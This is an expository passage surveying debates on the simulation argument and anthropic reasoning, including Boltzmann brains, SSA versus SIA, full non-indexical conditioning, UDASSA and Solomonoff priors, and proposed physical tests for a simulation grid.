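Schwarz also argues against the indifference principle, using Boltzmann brains. These are brains that form, complete with false memories, when particles happen to come together in the right arrangement. In a universe that lasts long enough, they could vastly outnumber ordinary observers. *Physics* stands for what we think we know about the physical world, including that we live on a planet about 150 million kilometres from a star. Suppose *Physics* also makes it very likely that many Boltzmann brains have experiences just like mine. *Boltzmann* is the hypothesis that I am one of them.

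1. A Boltzmann brain doesn't live on a planet, so P(Physics | Boltzmann) = 0.
2. By the indifference principle, P(Boltzmann | Physics) is high.
3. The probability that both are true is P(Physics) × P(Boltzmann | Physics), and it is also P(Boltzmann) × P(Physics | Boltzmann).
4. The second of these products is zero, so the first must be zero too. Since P(Boltzmann | Physics) is high, P(Physics) has to be zero.

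So we must give up either our physics or the indifference principle, and Schwarz gives up the principle. He thinks the simulation argument fails for the same reason, since its conclusion makes the methods behind its first premise unreliable. He grants that this is less clear if Chalmers is right. Simulated people could then be right about what exists around them and wrong only in thinking that nothing else exists. If so, evidence about what exists could support the argument without undermining itself.

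One weakness in the proof is that *Physics* includes a claim about where we live. If I assume that I live on a planet, I have ruled out being a Boltzmann brain. An indifference principle that covers only the observers I might be, given my evidence, then doesn't require me to be confident that I am one. If *Physics* includes only the claim that the universe contains planets, stars and a great many Boltzmann brains, indifference applies, but the first step fails because a Boltzmann brain can exist in a universe that also has planets. There is still the informal worry that a Boltzmann brain's memories of physics experiments would be accidents, so it would have no reason to believe the physics that predicted it. Some physicists reject the theory instead of the indifference principle. Sean Carroll treats a prediction of mostly Boltzmann brains as a reason to look for different cosmological models.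 *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument (2013)* uses reasoning parallel to the simulation argument to conclude that we are chance-formed observers, and then rejects the reasoning behind both.

### Builes's defence of indifference

In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, Builes defends a narrow version of the principle, which covers only observers who live in the same possible world and who, given my evidence, could be me. If I could be either of two duplicates in indistinguishable rooms, any credence other than 50% that I'm in the first room, such as 28.1%, would be arbitrary.

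Builes's main argument against Schwarz is that preferring simple worlds doesn't seem to justify thinking that I am undeceived in a world that contains both deceived and undeceived people. We may prefer a simple, law-governed world to a chaotic one, and that could justify a low prior for worlds where everyone is deceived. But a world that contains both kinds of people is equally simple whichever kind I am. Schwarz would need some other reason why rationality favours thinking that I am undeceived, and he mostly appeals to the verdict that sceptical scenarios deserve little credence.

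Builes adds that favouring one place leads to a strange disagreement. Suppose someone is about to torture the person in the second room. If I am confident that I'm in the first, my duplicate is equally confident of being there, because we have the same evidence and reason in the same way. Each of us expects the other to be tortured, and the one in the second room is wrong.

This defence is compatible with different views about what evidence is. Someone who counts having physical hands as part of their evidence can exclude every handless brain in a vat before applying the principle, so Builes hasn't shown that such a person must take simulation seriously. What the principle implies also depends on what exists. Presentists believe that only present things exist, while eternalists believe that the past and future are equally real. Builes argues that only eternalists have to be indifferent between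 themselves and future people, so a presentist can accept that simulated people will one day be the majority and deny that this is evidence that we are simulated. But this response wouldn't help a presentist who thinks there may already be many simulated people.

### Thomas replaces the ratio with an expectation

Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, accepts that simulated people would know little about the base level and builds an argument that doesn't depend on such knowledge. The usual argument that we are simulated starts from the premise that the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is high. Thomas starts instead from the premise that *if I am not simulated*, the *expected* ratio is high.

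The argument makes its estimate on the condition that I am not simulated, so that it doesn't undermine itself. If I am not simulated, the world I observe is the base level, and I can use ordinary science to estimate what its inhabitants will do. Because the argument uses the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people, large numbers of simulations don't have to be likely. A one in a thousand chance of a million simulated people per unsimulated person gives an expected ratio of 1,000, even though the actual ratio is almost certainly zero.

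Thomas works through an example with two possibilities. If I am not simulated, there is a 0.9 probability that no people like me are simulated and a 0.1 probability that there are 100 simulated people like me for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. The credences then have to stand in these proportions:

| What is true | Relative credence |
|---|---|
| There are no simulations, and I am not simulated | 9 |
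| There are 100 simulated people per unsimulated person, and I am not simulated | 1 |
| There are 100 simulated people per unsimulated person, and I am simulated | 100 |

The first two numbers come from the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The third comes from indifference, since in a world with 100 simulated people per unsimulated person, I am 100 times as likely to be simulated as not. The totals are 100 for being simulated and 10 for not being simulated, so the odds that I am simulated are 10 to 1. This is a minimum, because I might also be simulated in some way the table leaves out, for instance by beings in a world with no unsimulated people like me.

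The general proof repeats this step for every possible ratio r. My credence that I am simulated and the ratio is r must be r times my credence that I am not simulated and the ratio is r. Adding up over all values of r gives

P(simulated) ≥ E(ratio | not simulated) × P(not simulated),

and dividing both sides by P(not simulated) shows that the odds of being simulated are at least as high as the expected ratio. It is the arithmetic of the DNA case again, applied to many possible ratios at once.

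### The choice of reference class

The proof assumes that I know only that I belong to a certain reference class, which Thomas provisionally defines as people living on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. I know much more than that, so he needs the class to be what he calls admissible, meaning that the rest of my evidence doesn't change the odds that I'm simulated or the expected ratio given that I'm not. My name and address, for example, probably don't affect either.

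The conditions need to hold only roughly, but it can be hard to meet them and keep the expected ratio high. If I define the class by everything I know, I leave out no evidence, but simulators are unlikely to produce many people who fit such a detailed description. A looser definition may fit many simulated people, but it may also leave out evidence that I am not one of them.

Thomas's main example is the size of the universe. We normally think we know that it is more than ten billion years old and that vast stretches of it were lifeless for much of that time. Most simulated worlds would probably not be vast and mostly lifeless, because simulating a small inhabited region and making the rest look real takes less computation. If the reference class includes only people whose worlds really are vast and mostly lifeless, few simulated people belong to it. If it doesn't, our knowledge that the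 world is like this is extra evidence that we are not simulated.

Large enough numbers would solve the problem. If the expected ratio were a million, and one simulated world in a thousand really was vast and mostly lifeless, the narrower class would still have an expected ratio of 1,000. Thomas also suggests three philosophical replies, all tentatively:

- My evidence may include only how the world appears, and most simulated worlds could appear vast and lifeless.
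- Evidence may consist of what I know, but I may not know that the universe is vast, because the general appearances make it so likely that I am simulated.
- An unsimulated person may have the knowledge, but it may still be reasonable for them to give up the belief.

The second reply resembles the case of the zoo where most zebras are holograms, but it is less convincing. The zoo visitor knows that holograms are common, whereas the high expected ratio in Thomas's argument may come entirely from a small chance of an enormous number of simulations. It's less obvious that a small chance of widespread illusion can take away what I know.

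### Which ten per cent should one keep?

Under the averaging rule in the previous section, a 10% chance that nearly everyone is simulated would give a credence of only about 10% in being simulated. Thomas gets odds of 10 to 1 from the same number because his 10% refers to something different. The two people in the table below both think there are either no simulations or 100 simulated people per unsimulated person, and both obey the indifference principle.

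| | Gives simulations 10% overall | Gives simulations 10% if unsimulated |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in being simulated | 9.9% | 91% |
| Credence that there are simulations, overall | 10% | 92% |
| Credence that there are simulations, if unsimulated | 0.11% | 10% |

Carlsmith complains that Thomas gives us no reason to be the second person. Before hearing the argument, most people feel sure that they are unsimulated, so the two versions of the 10% are practically the same for them. They then learn from the argument that it is very unlikely that many people are simulated but they themselves are not. Carlsmith thinks that they should therefore greatly reduce their estimate of how many simulations there will be if they are unsimulated. He says that Thomas accepts the argument's conclusion but doesn't apply it to this forecast.

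Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a world in which simulations look prohibitively expensive, everyone abhors them, and an asteroid is almost certain to destroy the Earth. The world's perfectly calibrated forecasters, who assume they are unsimulated, still see a one in a trillion chance that humanity will create 10¹⁵ simulated people for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 1,000, so on Thomas's reasoning the odds are at least 1,000 to 1 that the forecasters are simulated. Carlsmith can't believe that they should respond this way to such strong evidence against simulations.

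Carlsmith was responding to Thomas's 2021 working paper, but the complaint also applies to the published 2024 version, which still uses ordinary evidence to estimate what will happen if we are unsimulated. Carlsmith acknowledges that the alternative has an awkward consequence too. The first person in the table has to say that if they are unsimulated, there is only about a one in 900 chance of simulations that they would otherwise have thought 10% likely. It is strange that learning they are unsimulated should tell them so much about what engineers will build. Which person is right depends on whether a possible world deserves extra credence because it contains more people one might be.

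### What would finding simulations show?

We might one day have better evidence than forecasts. Greene quotes Bostrom as writing in 2006 that if we were about to switch on ancestor-simulations, we could be highly confident that we are simulated ourselves. We would then know that civilisations can reach maturity and want to run simulations, which would be strong evidence against the first two of his three propositions. Greene agrees and concludes that people who create ancestor-simulations should believe they already live in one.

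We would not normally be in the simulations we had created, because their inhabitants, like the squid people, would have different experiences from ours. Exact copies of us would be an exception, as in the case of Dr. Evil. Our simulations could be evidence only about what other civilisations do, including any that might be simulating us.

Thomas replies that finding simulations could instead be strong evidence that we are *not* simulated, a point he credits to Peter Lewis's *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument* (2013). The reason is that most simulated worlds probably contain no simulations. Suppose that one base-level world runs 100 simulated worlds, each of these runs 100 more, and the process stops there. Then 10,000 of the 10,101 worlds, or 99%, contain no simulations. Someone at the base level is certain to find simulations, while someone in a simulated world has only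 about a 1% chance of finding any.

But in the same example, 100 of the 101 worlds that contain simulations are themselves simulated. How the discovery changes someone's credence depends on what they believed before and on whether simulated worlds can run their own simulations. The next table uses the same two people as the previous one. It assumes that all worlds have equal populations and that the simulations these people find are genuine.

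| | Credence in being simulated if the 100 simulated worlds each run 100 more | Credence in being simulated if they run none |
|---|---|---|
| Gave simulations 10% overall | Rises from 10% to 99% | Falls from 9.9% to 0% |
| Gave simulations 10% if unsimulated | Falls from 99.9% to 99% | Falls from 91% to 0% |

Bostrom and Greene are right about the top left case, where the discovery mainly shows that simulations happen at all. In the other three, the discovery lowers the credence. Bostrom's FAQ gives some support to the right-hand column. He suggests that simulators would stop simulated civilisations from running simulations to save computing power, so most civilisations would be simulated ones that never run any. But his 2006 claim was about people who are *about to* switch simulations on, and simulators could let a civilisation get that far before stopping it. Having run simulations for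 years would be much better evidence of living at the base level than being ready to start.

It would also matter whether the simulations were genuine. Thomas notes that someone who found a secret laboratory would see machines that appeared to be running simulated worlds, but they could not directly observe what was happening inside them. Simulators could fake those machines with far fewer resources than they would need to run billions of extra minds. The discovery would then be strong evidence that we are simulated only if simulated people were much more likely than unsimulated people to find such a laboratory, and Thomas sees no reason to think they would be.

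## How should one weigh the places one might be?

The two main rules for weighing the places one might be differ on whether a more populous world deserves extra credence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a person should reason as if they were a random draw from the observers who actually exist in their reference class, the set of observers among whom they count themselves. A world gets no extra weight under this rule for being populous. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a person should weight each possible world by the number of observers in it they might be, so a world with ten times as many gets ten times the weight.

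A small case shows how much the rules' answers can differ. A fair coin toss decided which of two worlds exists. The lonely world contains one observer, who is not simulated. The crowded world contains that observer and 99 simulated ones with exactly the same evidence. Alice knows all this and that she is one of these observers. How confident should she be that she is simulated?

Under SSA, each world keeps its 50% probability. In the crowded world, 99 of the 100 observers are simulated, so her credence that she is simulated is 0.5 × 0.99, or 0.495. Under SIA, the crowded world has 100 times the weight of the lonely one. She is then equally likely to be any of 101 observers, 99 of them simulated, so her credence is 99/101, or about 0.98.

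| What is true | Credence under SSA | Credence under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely world, Alice is unsimulated | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| Crowded world, Alice is unsimulated | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Crowded world, Alice is simulated | 0.495 | 0.980 |

Thomas's premise was that the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is high if one is not simulated. To find that ratio for Alice, we ignore the bottom row. Under SIA the two remaining possibilities are equally likely, so the expected ratio is half of 99, or 49.5. Under SSA the lonely world is 100 times likelier than the crowded one, so the expected ratio is 99/101, or about 1. Thomas's proof is correct under both assumptions, since these ratios match the odds in the table. But only someone who already accepts SIA, or something like it, will find the expected ratio high.

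Of the two people in the previous section who kept different versions of "10%", the one who gave simulations 10% overall was following SSA, and the other was following SIA. Carlsmith objected that Thomas gives no reason to think like the second person. SIA would be such a reason, and Carlsmith defends it over SSA in another chapter of the same thesis.

### Who belongs in the reference class?

The main problem with SSA is that its answer depends on who is in the reference class. SSA multiplies each world's prior probability by the share of the reference class that has the reasoner's evidence (Neal 2006, *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*). Suppose that both of Alice's possible worlds also contain 9,900 chimpanzees, and that the crowded world contains 9,900 digital minds who know they are simulated. Alice can tell that she is neither a chimpanzee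 nor one of these digital minds.

| Who is in the class | Share with Alice's evidence, lonely world | Share with Alice's evidence, crowded world | Credence in being simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only observers with her evidence | 1 | 1 | 0.495 |
| Also the digital minds | 1 | 1/100 | 0.010 |
| Also the chimpanzees | 1/9,901 | 1/100 | 0.980 |
| All of them | 1/9,901 | 1/199 | 0.970 |

The worlds are the same in every row. Defenders of SSA compare the choice of class to the choice of a prior, which also varies between people. Neal answers that a prior expresses a belief about the world, whereas a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgment about who counts, which shouldn't affect beliefs about the facts. SIA avoids the problem because it multiplies each world's weight by the size of the class and SSA's formula then divides by the same number, leaving only the number of observers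 with Alice's evidence. Under SIA, her credence is 0.980 in every row.

Neal also tests the rules by imagining companions who share everything they know. Suppose there are ten humans and, with equal odds, either ten or a thousand Martians, and each human has a different Martian pen pal. A human was certain to get a pen pal either way, so they learn nothing from having one. A Martian was certain to get one if there are ten Martians, but had only a 1% chance if there are a thousand. If each uses SSA with their own species as the class, the Martian favours ten Martians by 100 to 1 and the human has even odds, even after they have told each other everything. They would agree if they used one class that included both species, but then nobody could pick a class without first knowing everyone they ought to agree with. Under SIA they agree whichever class they use.

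SSA also leads to the doomsday argument. Someone alive today is roughly the 60 billionth human. A random human is a thousand times more likely to be the 60 billionth if there will be 200 billion humans in all than if there will be 200 trillion. So SSA takes the odds of early extinction we estimate from risks like asteroids and wars and multiplies them by a thousand. SIA cancels this shift because it gives the larger future a thousand times more weight to begin with.

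### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA also has an embarrassing consequence. If two theories of cosmology fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one predicts about ten trillion intelligent species and the other predicts about ten, a philosopher who accepts SIA will think the first theory is a trillion times more likely without making any new observations. If physicists then run an experiment that appears to refute that theory, the philosopher will conclude that they made a mistake or committed fraud, since either is much more likely than a one-in-a-trillion chance. Nick Bostrom rejected SIA because of this case. Carlsmith says we should consider accepting the consequence, awkward as it is.

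Part of the case for accepting it comes from Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle with the same structure as Alice's. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory of the earlier waking. When she wakes, SSA (with only her own wakings in the reference class) gives heads a probability of 1/2, and SIA gives it 1/3. Neal supposes that at every waking she can take a bet that wins $2 on tails and loses $3 on heads. If she puts heads at 1/2 and considers each bet separately, she expects to lose 50 cents and refuses. But if she always accepts, she wins a total of $4 on tails and loses $3 on heads, an average gain of 50 cents per coin toss.

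Neal finds the arguments for 1/3 conclusive. But a defender of 1/2 can reply that Beauty bets twice if the coin lands tails, so once she accounts for this, she should accept the bet even at a credence of 1/2. The betting argument shows which policy makes money but doesn't settle what she should believe, because two different beliefs can support the same policy.

### Conditioning on everything one remembers

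Neal thinks SIA usually gives the right answers, but he considers both rules ad hoc and proposes another that needs no reference class. Under his rule, a person takes into account that *someone* with all their memories exists, but not that they are that someone. Philosophers call the omitted information indexical, so Neal calls his method full non-indexical conditioning, or FNC.

Neal shows with an example why the trivial details matter. A researcher recruits between 1 and 20 subjects, each number being equally likely, and has every subject toss a coin three times. One subject gets heads, tails, tails. A study with 20 subjects was 20 times as likely to recruit her as a study with one, so she should be 9.5% confident that there are 20 subjects and 0.48% confident that she is the only one. If she takes into account only that *some* subject recorded this sequence, she gets 6.9% and 0.93% instead.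 She gets the right figures if she also takes into account that this subject has her hair colour, went to a school just like hers, and shares her opinion of rice pudding. Such a person is so rare that a study with twice as many subjects is almost exactly twice as likely to include one.

In Alice's case, the result depends on how similar the simulated observers are to her. If they are merely people of the same general kind, each with a tiny chance ε of having exactly her memories, then the chance that someone has her memories is ε in the lonely world and about 100ε in the crowded one. FNC therefore gives 0.98, as SIA does. If they are exact copies, someone with her memories exists in either world, so FNC leaves the coin at 50%. Splitting the crowded world's 50% evenly among its observers then gives 0.495 again.

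Neal restricts the method to universes so small that they are unlikely to contain two people with exactly the same memories. That is a serious restriction for someone who wonders whether they are simulated. Xu and Shulman (2021) point out in *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* that the method works only if there are no such duplicates, but it favours populous worlds so strongly that it predicts a great many of them.

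Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, agree with Neal that one should use all of one's memories, but they put back the indexical information. In their version, called full indexical conditioning, Alice learns that someone with her memories exists and also that a random draw from all observers picked her:

P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected | Alice exists).

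If the simulated people only resemble her, this comes to ε × 1 in the lonely world and 100ε × 1/100 in the crowded one. These are equal, so her credence in each side of the coin stays at 50% and her credence in being simulated returns to 0.495.

They add the second factor because they think FNC turns its users into presumptuous philosophers. They imagine Alice, who is in a prison cell and knows no astronomy. She starts out thinking that the chance of life arising on a suitable planet could be almost any order of magnitude. Under FNC, her existence alone makes her 99.9% sure that this chance is above one in a thousand, and hence that the Milky Way is full of life. With the selection factor, she learns only that the universe was reasonably likely to produce at least one observer somewhere.

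The prison cell example would not change Neal's mind. He splits the presumptuous philosopher problem into two cases. He thinks the philosopher is right if the rival theories differ only in how densely observers fill the universe, as they do for the prisoner, but that no clear conclusion follows if they differ in how large the universe is. His main argument, the one about companions, has little force against Brewer and colleagues, because they use one broad class for everybody, and companions who share a class agree.

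Brewer and colleagues also argue that the choice of class is harmless as long as the class is large enough. In their example, Alice was born in Wales and doesn't know any country's population. Her birthplace should raise her credence that Wales has more people than the United States from 1/2 to 3/4. The result is the same whether she counts herself among the people of those two countries or among everyone in the United Kingdom and North America, because the larger class only multiplies one unknown proportion by another. This is a good answer when the proportions are unknown. But in the table of chimpanzees and digital minds, the numbers are fixed, and one large class gives a credence of 0.98 while another gives 0.01. Brewer and colleagues leave a formal theory of reference classes for later work.

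### Doomsday again, and how simulations change it

SIA escapes the original doomsday argument, but Katja Grace has shown that it leads to another one. The sky looks empty, so at least one step from a lifeless planet to a civilisation that spreads across galaxies must be very improbable. This obstacle is known as the Great Filter. SIA favours worlds with many civilisations at our stage. The early steps are easy in such worlds, so the hard step must lie ahead of us.

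Suppose the empty sky shows that the chance of a star producing a civilisation like ours, multiplied by the chance of such a civilisation spreading, is about 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose also that every power of ten from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 is equally likely beforehand for the chance of a star producing one. SIA gives each power of ten about ten times the weight of the one below. We should then be about 90% confident that this chance is above one in ten, and so that our chance of ever spreading is below one in a billion.

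Xu and Shulman don't endorse SIA, but they argue that someone who does should conclude, unlike Grace, that we are probably simulated by a civilisation that got past the filter. Grace assumes that observers in our position exist only in real young civilisations. But a civilisation that spread across galaxies could use a small part of its resources to simulate a trillion times as many such observers as a universe of short-lived civilisations would contain. SIA would then favour the universe with simulations by a trillion to one. Doubts about feasibility make little difference, because even someone who thinks there is only a one in a million chance that such simulations are possible gets odds of about a million to one.

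This is less comforting than it sounds. If we assume we are *not* simulated, the simulated observers drop out of the calculation and Grace's conclusion applies in full again. If we are simulated, the simulators are the ones who got past the filter. Simulating one young planet takes far less computation than simulating a civilisation that fills galaxies, so our simulation may well end before we spread into space.

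### When there are infinitely many observers

Both SSA and SIA require counting observers, which gives no definite answer in an infinite world. Suppose an infinite universe has one unsimulated observer and 99 simulated ones on every planet, all with Alice's evidence. The natural answer is that 99% of them are simulated. But one could also list the same observers by taking the unsimulated ones from the first two planets, then one simulated observer, then the next two unsimulated ones, and so on. Everybody eventually gets a place on this list, and a third of the people on it are simulated. Counting inside larger and larger spheres gives 99% again, but in a less regular universe the fraction may never converge. SIA has the further problem that it gives an infinite world infinitely more weight than any finite one, whatever the evidence.

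Giving all the observers equal credence doesn't work either. If each gets the same positive amount, the total is infinite, and if each gets zero, the total is zero. So some must get more than others. One proposal is to make an observer's weight depend on the length of the shortest program that could describe them. It borrows a prior from the theory of prediction. Ray Solomonoff introduced this prior in the 1960s, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) explains it step by step.

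1. Write the observations so far as a string of bits, x, and choose a programming language in which one can express any computation.
2. Give each program the weight 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for every bit, so each extra bit halves the weight.
3. Add up the weights of all the programs whose output begins with x, skipping any that merely tack extra bits onto a shorter program that already works. Call the total M(x).
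4. To predict the next bit, divide the weight of the programs that continue with that bit by the total. The probability of a 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is the string x with a 1 added at the end.

The weights in step 3 make up the universal prior. A string's description length is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so the shortest programs usually contribute most of the total.

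Suppose the observations are ten zeros and only three programs matter. A 10-bit program prints zeros forever, a 13-bit program does the same in a clumsier way, and another 13-bit program prints ten zeros and then ones. The 10-bit program has eight times the weight of either of the others. Of ten units of weight, nine predict another zero, so the probability of a zero is 90%. A prediction gains support when a short program makes it, and also when many programs do. (Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 100%. Rescaling them fixes this.)

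### The cost of an address

Dai applied this prior to the question of which observer one is, and the resulting rule is called UDASSA, for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* explains that the rule treats each moment of someone's experience as a pattern of information. A person should expect to have a given experience in proportion to that pattern's weight in the universal prior.

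A program that spelled out a human experience bit by bit would be enormously long. Finney strongly suspects that the shortest programs do the job in two stages. They compute a whole universe from its laws and starting state, and then pick out the observer from it. The bits needed for the second stage are the location cost, and the observer's weight is roughly

2^−(bits for the universe + location cost).

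This solves the problem with infinite worlds. Nearly all the observers in an endless universe have extremely long addresses, so their weights shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. Copies still count because each has its own address, but they don't all count equally. A simulated copy can outweigh the person it copies. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Observer with Alice's evidence | Bits for the universe | Location cost | Relative weight |
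|---|---|---|---|
| The original, on an ordinary planet | 300 | 200 | 1 |
| A copy, in a computer at an easily described spot in the same universe | 300 | 190 | 1,024 |

A head count gives Alice a 50% chance of being the copy. UDASSA gives her a 99.9% chance, because the copy's address is ten bits shorter, which makes its weight 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the original's. About a thousand ordinary Alices would together have the same weight as one conspicuous copy. A copy in a universe with more complicated laws could have the same weight, for example if the laws took 340 bits to describe and its address took only 150. A simulated observer's address must also include instructions for reading her experience out of the computer's memory, which makes it longer and lowers her weight.

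An observer's weight also depends on their size. *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, a post to the mailing list where people worked out these ideas, makes an observer's weight proportional to the share of the universe's resources that goes into them. If the address is a position in space, an observer who takes up twice as much room has twice as many addresses.

UDASSA doesn't settle the dispute between SSA and SIA, because it can give either answer depending on the lengths of the observers' addresses. If every observer in Alice's original two worlds has an address of the same length, the crowded world has 100 times the weight of the lonely one, and her credence in being simulated is SIA's 0.98. But perhaps the shortest address first finds everyone who has her evidence and then specifies which of them is meant. That last part takes no bits for the lonely observer and about 6.6 bits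 for each of the hundred, because 2^6.6 is roughly 100. Each of the hundred then has a hundredth of the lonely observer's weight, so the two worlds have equal weight and her credence is SSA's 0.495.

*Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* finds the second pattern in Solomonoff's method, with a strange consequence. After someone is copied once, it takes an extra bit to specify which of the two they are. If an assassin then shoots the copy, that bit is no longer needed, so the survivor's weight doubles.

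### Whose programming language?

Description length depends on the language. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. Neth notes that in a sufficiently perverse language the order reverses, and the prior then predicts that the zeros are about to stop. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, made this dependence on language one of the main objections to the rule. There are infinitely many universal languages, and we don't even know what a justification for preferring one would look like. *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* records that Dai had since moved away from UDASSA.

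The usual reply is that the choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate. A translator of fixed length, put in front of a program, lets it run in another language, so description lengths in the two languages differ by a limited number of bits. Leike and Hutter note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that when a computable process determines the data, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the data's description length. Changing the language therefore adds only a limited number of mistakes.

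The reply works for ordinary forecasting but not for Alice. If her copy is exact and stays exact, the two will always have the same evidence, so no amount of data can correct a bad starting ratio. Her copy's advantage in the table was ten bits, and a translator might easily take hundreds, more than enough to reverse it. Leike and Hutter found that a bad choice of language can also have permanent effects when an agent acts on the prior. They construct a language in which the idealised agent AIXI gives very high probability to never getting any reward again if it departs from some arbitrary policy. AIXI then follows that policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so, so it never finds out that it was wrong.

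A separate problem is that nobody can compute the universal prior. To find the shortest program that prints a given string, one would have to run all the shorter ones, and some of those run for a very long time without printing anything. There is no general method for telling which of them will eventually print the string. Finney concedes this in his summary and settles for approximations. Neth argues that users of the prior can't both rely on approximations and dismiss the choice of language on the grounds that the priors converge with more data. The true priors for different languages do converge, but the approximations that people can compute don't always.

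The preference for short addresses is also odd. Imagine two identical rooms, numbered 1 and 2, whose occupants have the same evidence. Suppose the shortest way to locate someone is by room number in binary. "1" has one digit and "10" has two, so on this view each occupant should be twice as confident of being in room 1 as of being in room 2. Each will then accept a bet that pays $40 in room 1 and costs $60 in room 2, because the expected gain is two thirds of $40 minus one third of $60, or about $6.67. Together they are certain to lose $20. Builes's argument against favouring one of two indistinguishable rooms applies fully here, since the length of a binary number is a strange reason to think that one is in a particular room.

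If addresses are positions in space, UDASSA gives a simulated person twice the weight when the computer running her has wires twice as thick. Suppose the simulators let her choose between moving to a computer with wires half as thick and a coin toss that ends the simulation on tails. Under UDASSA, the two options are equally bad, although she would never notice the move.

Defenders of the rule can say that the shortest addresses probably involve neither room numbers nor wires. But then nobody knows what they do involve, so the rule gives little practical guidance. If Alice has no idea whether she or her copy has the shorter address, it makes sense for her to split her credence evenly. That amounts to counting heads, which works well enough in a finite world.

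### Müller's doubt

All these rules assume that Alice *is* one of the observers and doesn't know which. The physicist Markus Müller (2024) rejects this assumption. He imagines a terminally ill patient who has signed a contract with a company called AfterMath. Shortly after the patient dies, the company will scan them, destroying the body, and a few days later it will run them in a simulated world. In Müller's view, even knowing everything physical about the scanner and the computer wouldn't tell us whether the patient should expect to wake up there.

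In *Realism about the external world* (2026), Kelvin McQueen and Müller debate Müller's alternative. Müller holds that a person at a given moment is a pattern of information that isn't located in any world. Alice and her 99 exact copies would then be a single pattern, and there would be no further fact about which of them she is. There is still a chance that one pattern comes next rather than another. Müller sets this chance with the same ratio as in step 4, but he takes it to be a law of nature rather than a rule for forming beliefs. He argues that the familiar physical world then emerges as a prediction, because a mind with a long and orderly history will usually continue as if it lived in a world with simple laws. McQueen, who believes in an external physical world, objects to the framework as a whole and to its treatment of Boltzmann brains.

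The current version of the theory assumes that minds never forget anything, which Müller admits is a simplification. To deal with the choice of language, he accepts as predictions only statistical claims that hold in every language. That seems to exclude the patient's question, because the odds of one particular next experience vary from language to language.

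## What can the laws of physics tell someone inside a simulation?

Some physicists look for traces that a computer simulating our world would leave in it. Others ask whether any computer could run our laws of physics. The computer scientist Paul Christiano has suggested that the form of these laws could be a clue to who is running the simulation. These inferences depend on different assumptions about the universe outside, and much of the disagreement is about how closely that universe would have to resemble ours.

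### Looking for a grid

Physicists already simulate very small pieces of the world. To calculate the strong nuclear force, which holds protons and neutrons together, they model a box a few femtometres wide. A femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the size of a proton. A computer can't store a value for every point of continuous space, so they use a cubic grid with points a fraction of a femtometre apart. *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012) supposes that our universe is a far larger simulation of the same kind and works out what its inhabitants might notice.

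In ordinary space, a particle's energy depends on how much momentum it has but not on which way it is going. On a cubic grid the direction matters too. If the spacing is b, a massless particle such as a photon, with momentum k₁, k₂ and k₃ along the three axes, has an energy E given by

sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2),

in units that set the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant to 1. When the momentum is far below 1/b, this reduces to the usual E² = k₁² + k₂² + k₃², and nobody could tell that there was a grid. Near 1/b the difference is large. A sine can't exceed 1, so the energy has a maximum, which is about 1.8/b along the edges of the grid's cubes and about 2.6/b along their long diagonals.

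Only extremely energetic particles could reveal a fine grid, so the best place to look is among cosmic rays, which reach energies of about 10²⁰ electronvolts. Physicists expect few above roughly that energy even without a grid, because such particles lose energy when they collide with microwave radiation left over from the early universe. A grid with a spacing of about 10⁻¹² femtometres would impose a limit at about the same energy. A coarser grid would have kept cosmic rays from reaching the energies we observe, so the spacing can't be larger than this. If the spacing is close to that bound, the directions of the most energetic rays should show the symmetry of a cube. But a much finer grid would stay hidden, because rays energetic enough to reveal it would lose their energy to the microwave radiation.

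Beane and colleagues also considered the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, which a crude grid would slightly alter. This gave a bound on the grid spacing thousands of times weaker than the one from cosmic rays. Programmers can remove the effect on the muon by adding a standard correction to their equations, though the limit on cosmic-ray energies would be harder to hide. The three physicists think all but the earliest universe simulations would include such corrections.

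If no cubic pattern turns up, that rules out only a uniform grid coarse enough to produce one. A uniform grid would be a strange choice for simulators who wanted to save computing power. In present-day calculations, the amount of computation grows roughly as L⁵/b⁶, where L is the width of the simulated region and b is the grid spacing, so halving the spacing multiplies the computation by 64. If the same rule held at smaller spacings, going from 0.1 femtometres to 10⁻¹² would multiply it by 10⁶⁶. Bostrom calls it extremely wasteful to simulate the whole observable universe on a uniform grid. He expects simulators to use a rough model of the inhabitants' surroundings to give them plausible impressions, and to adjust their instrument readings where necessary.

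A null result from the cosmic-ray test would be only weak evidence that we are not simulated. Suppose that 1% of simulated people live on a grid that the test would detect. A null result then has a probability of 99% if we are simulated and 100% if we are not, so the Bayes factor is 0.99. Someone who began with a 20% credence in being simulated should lower it to 19.8%.

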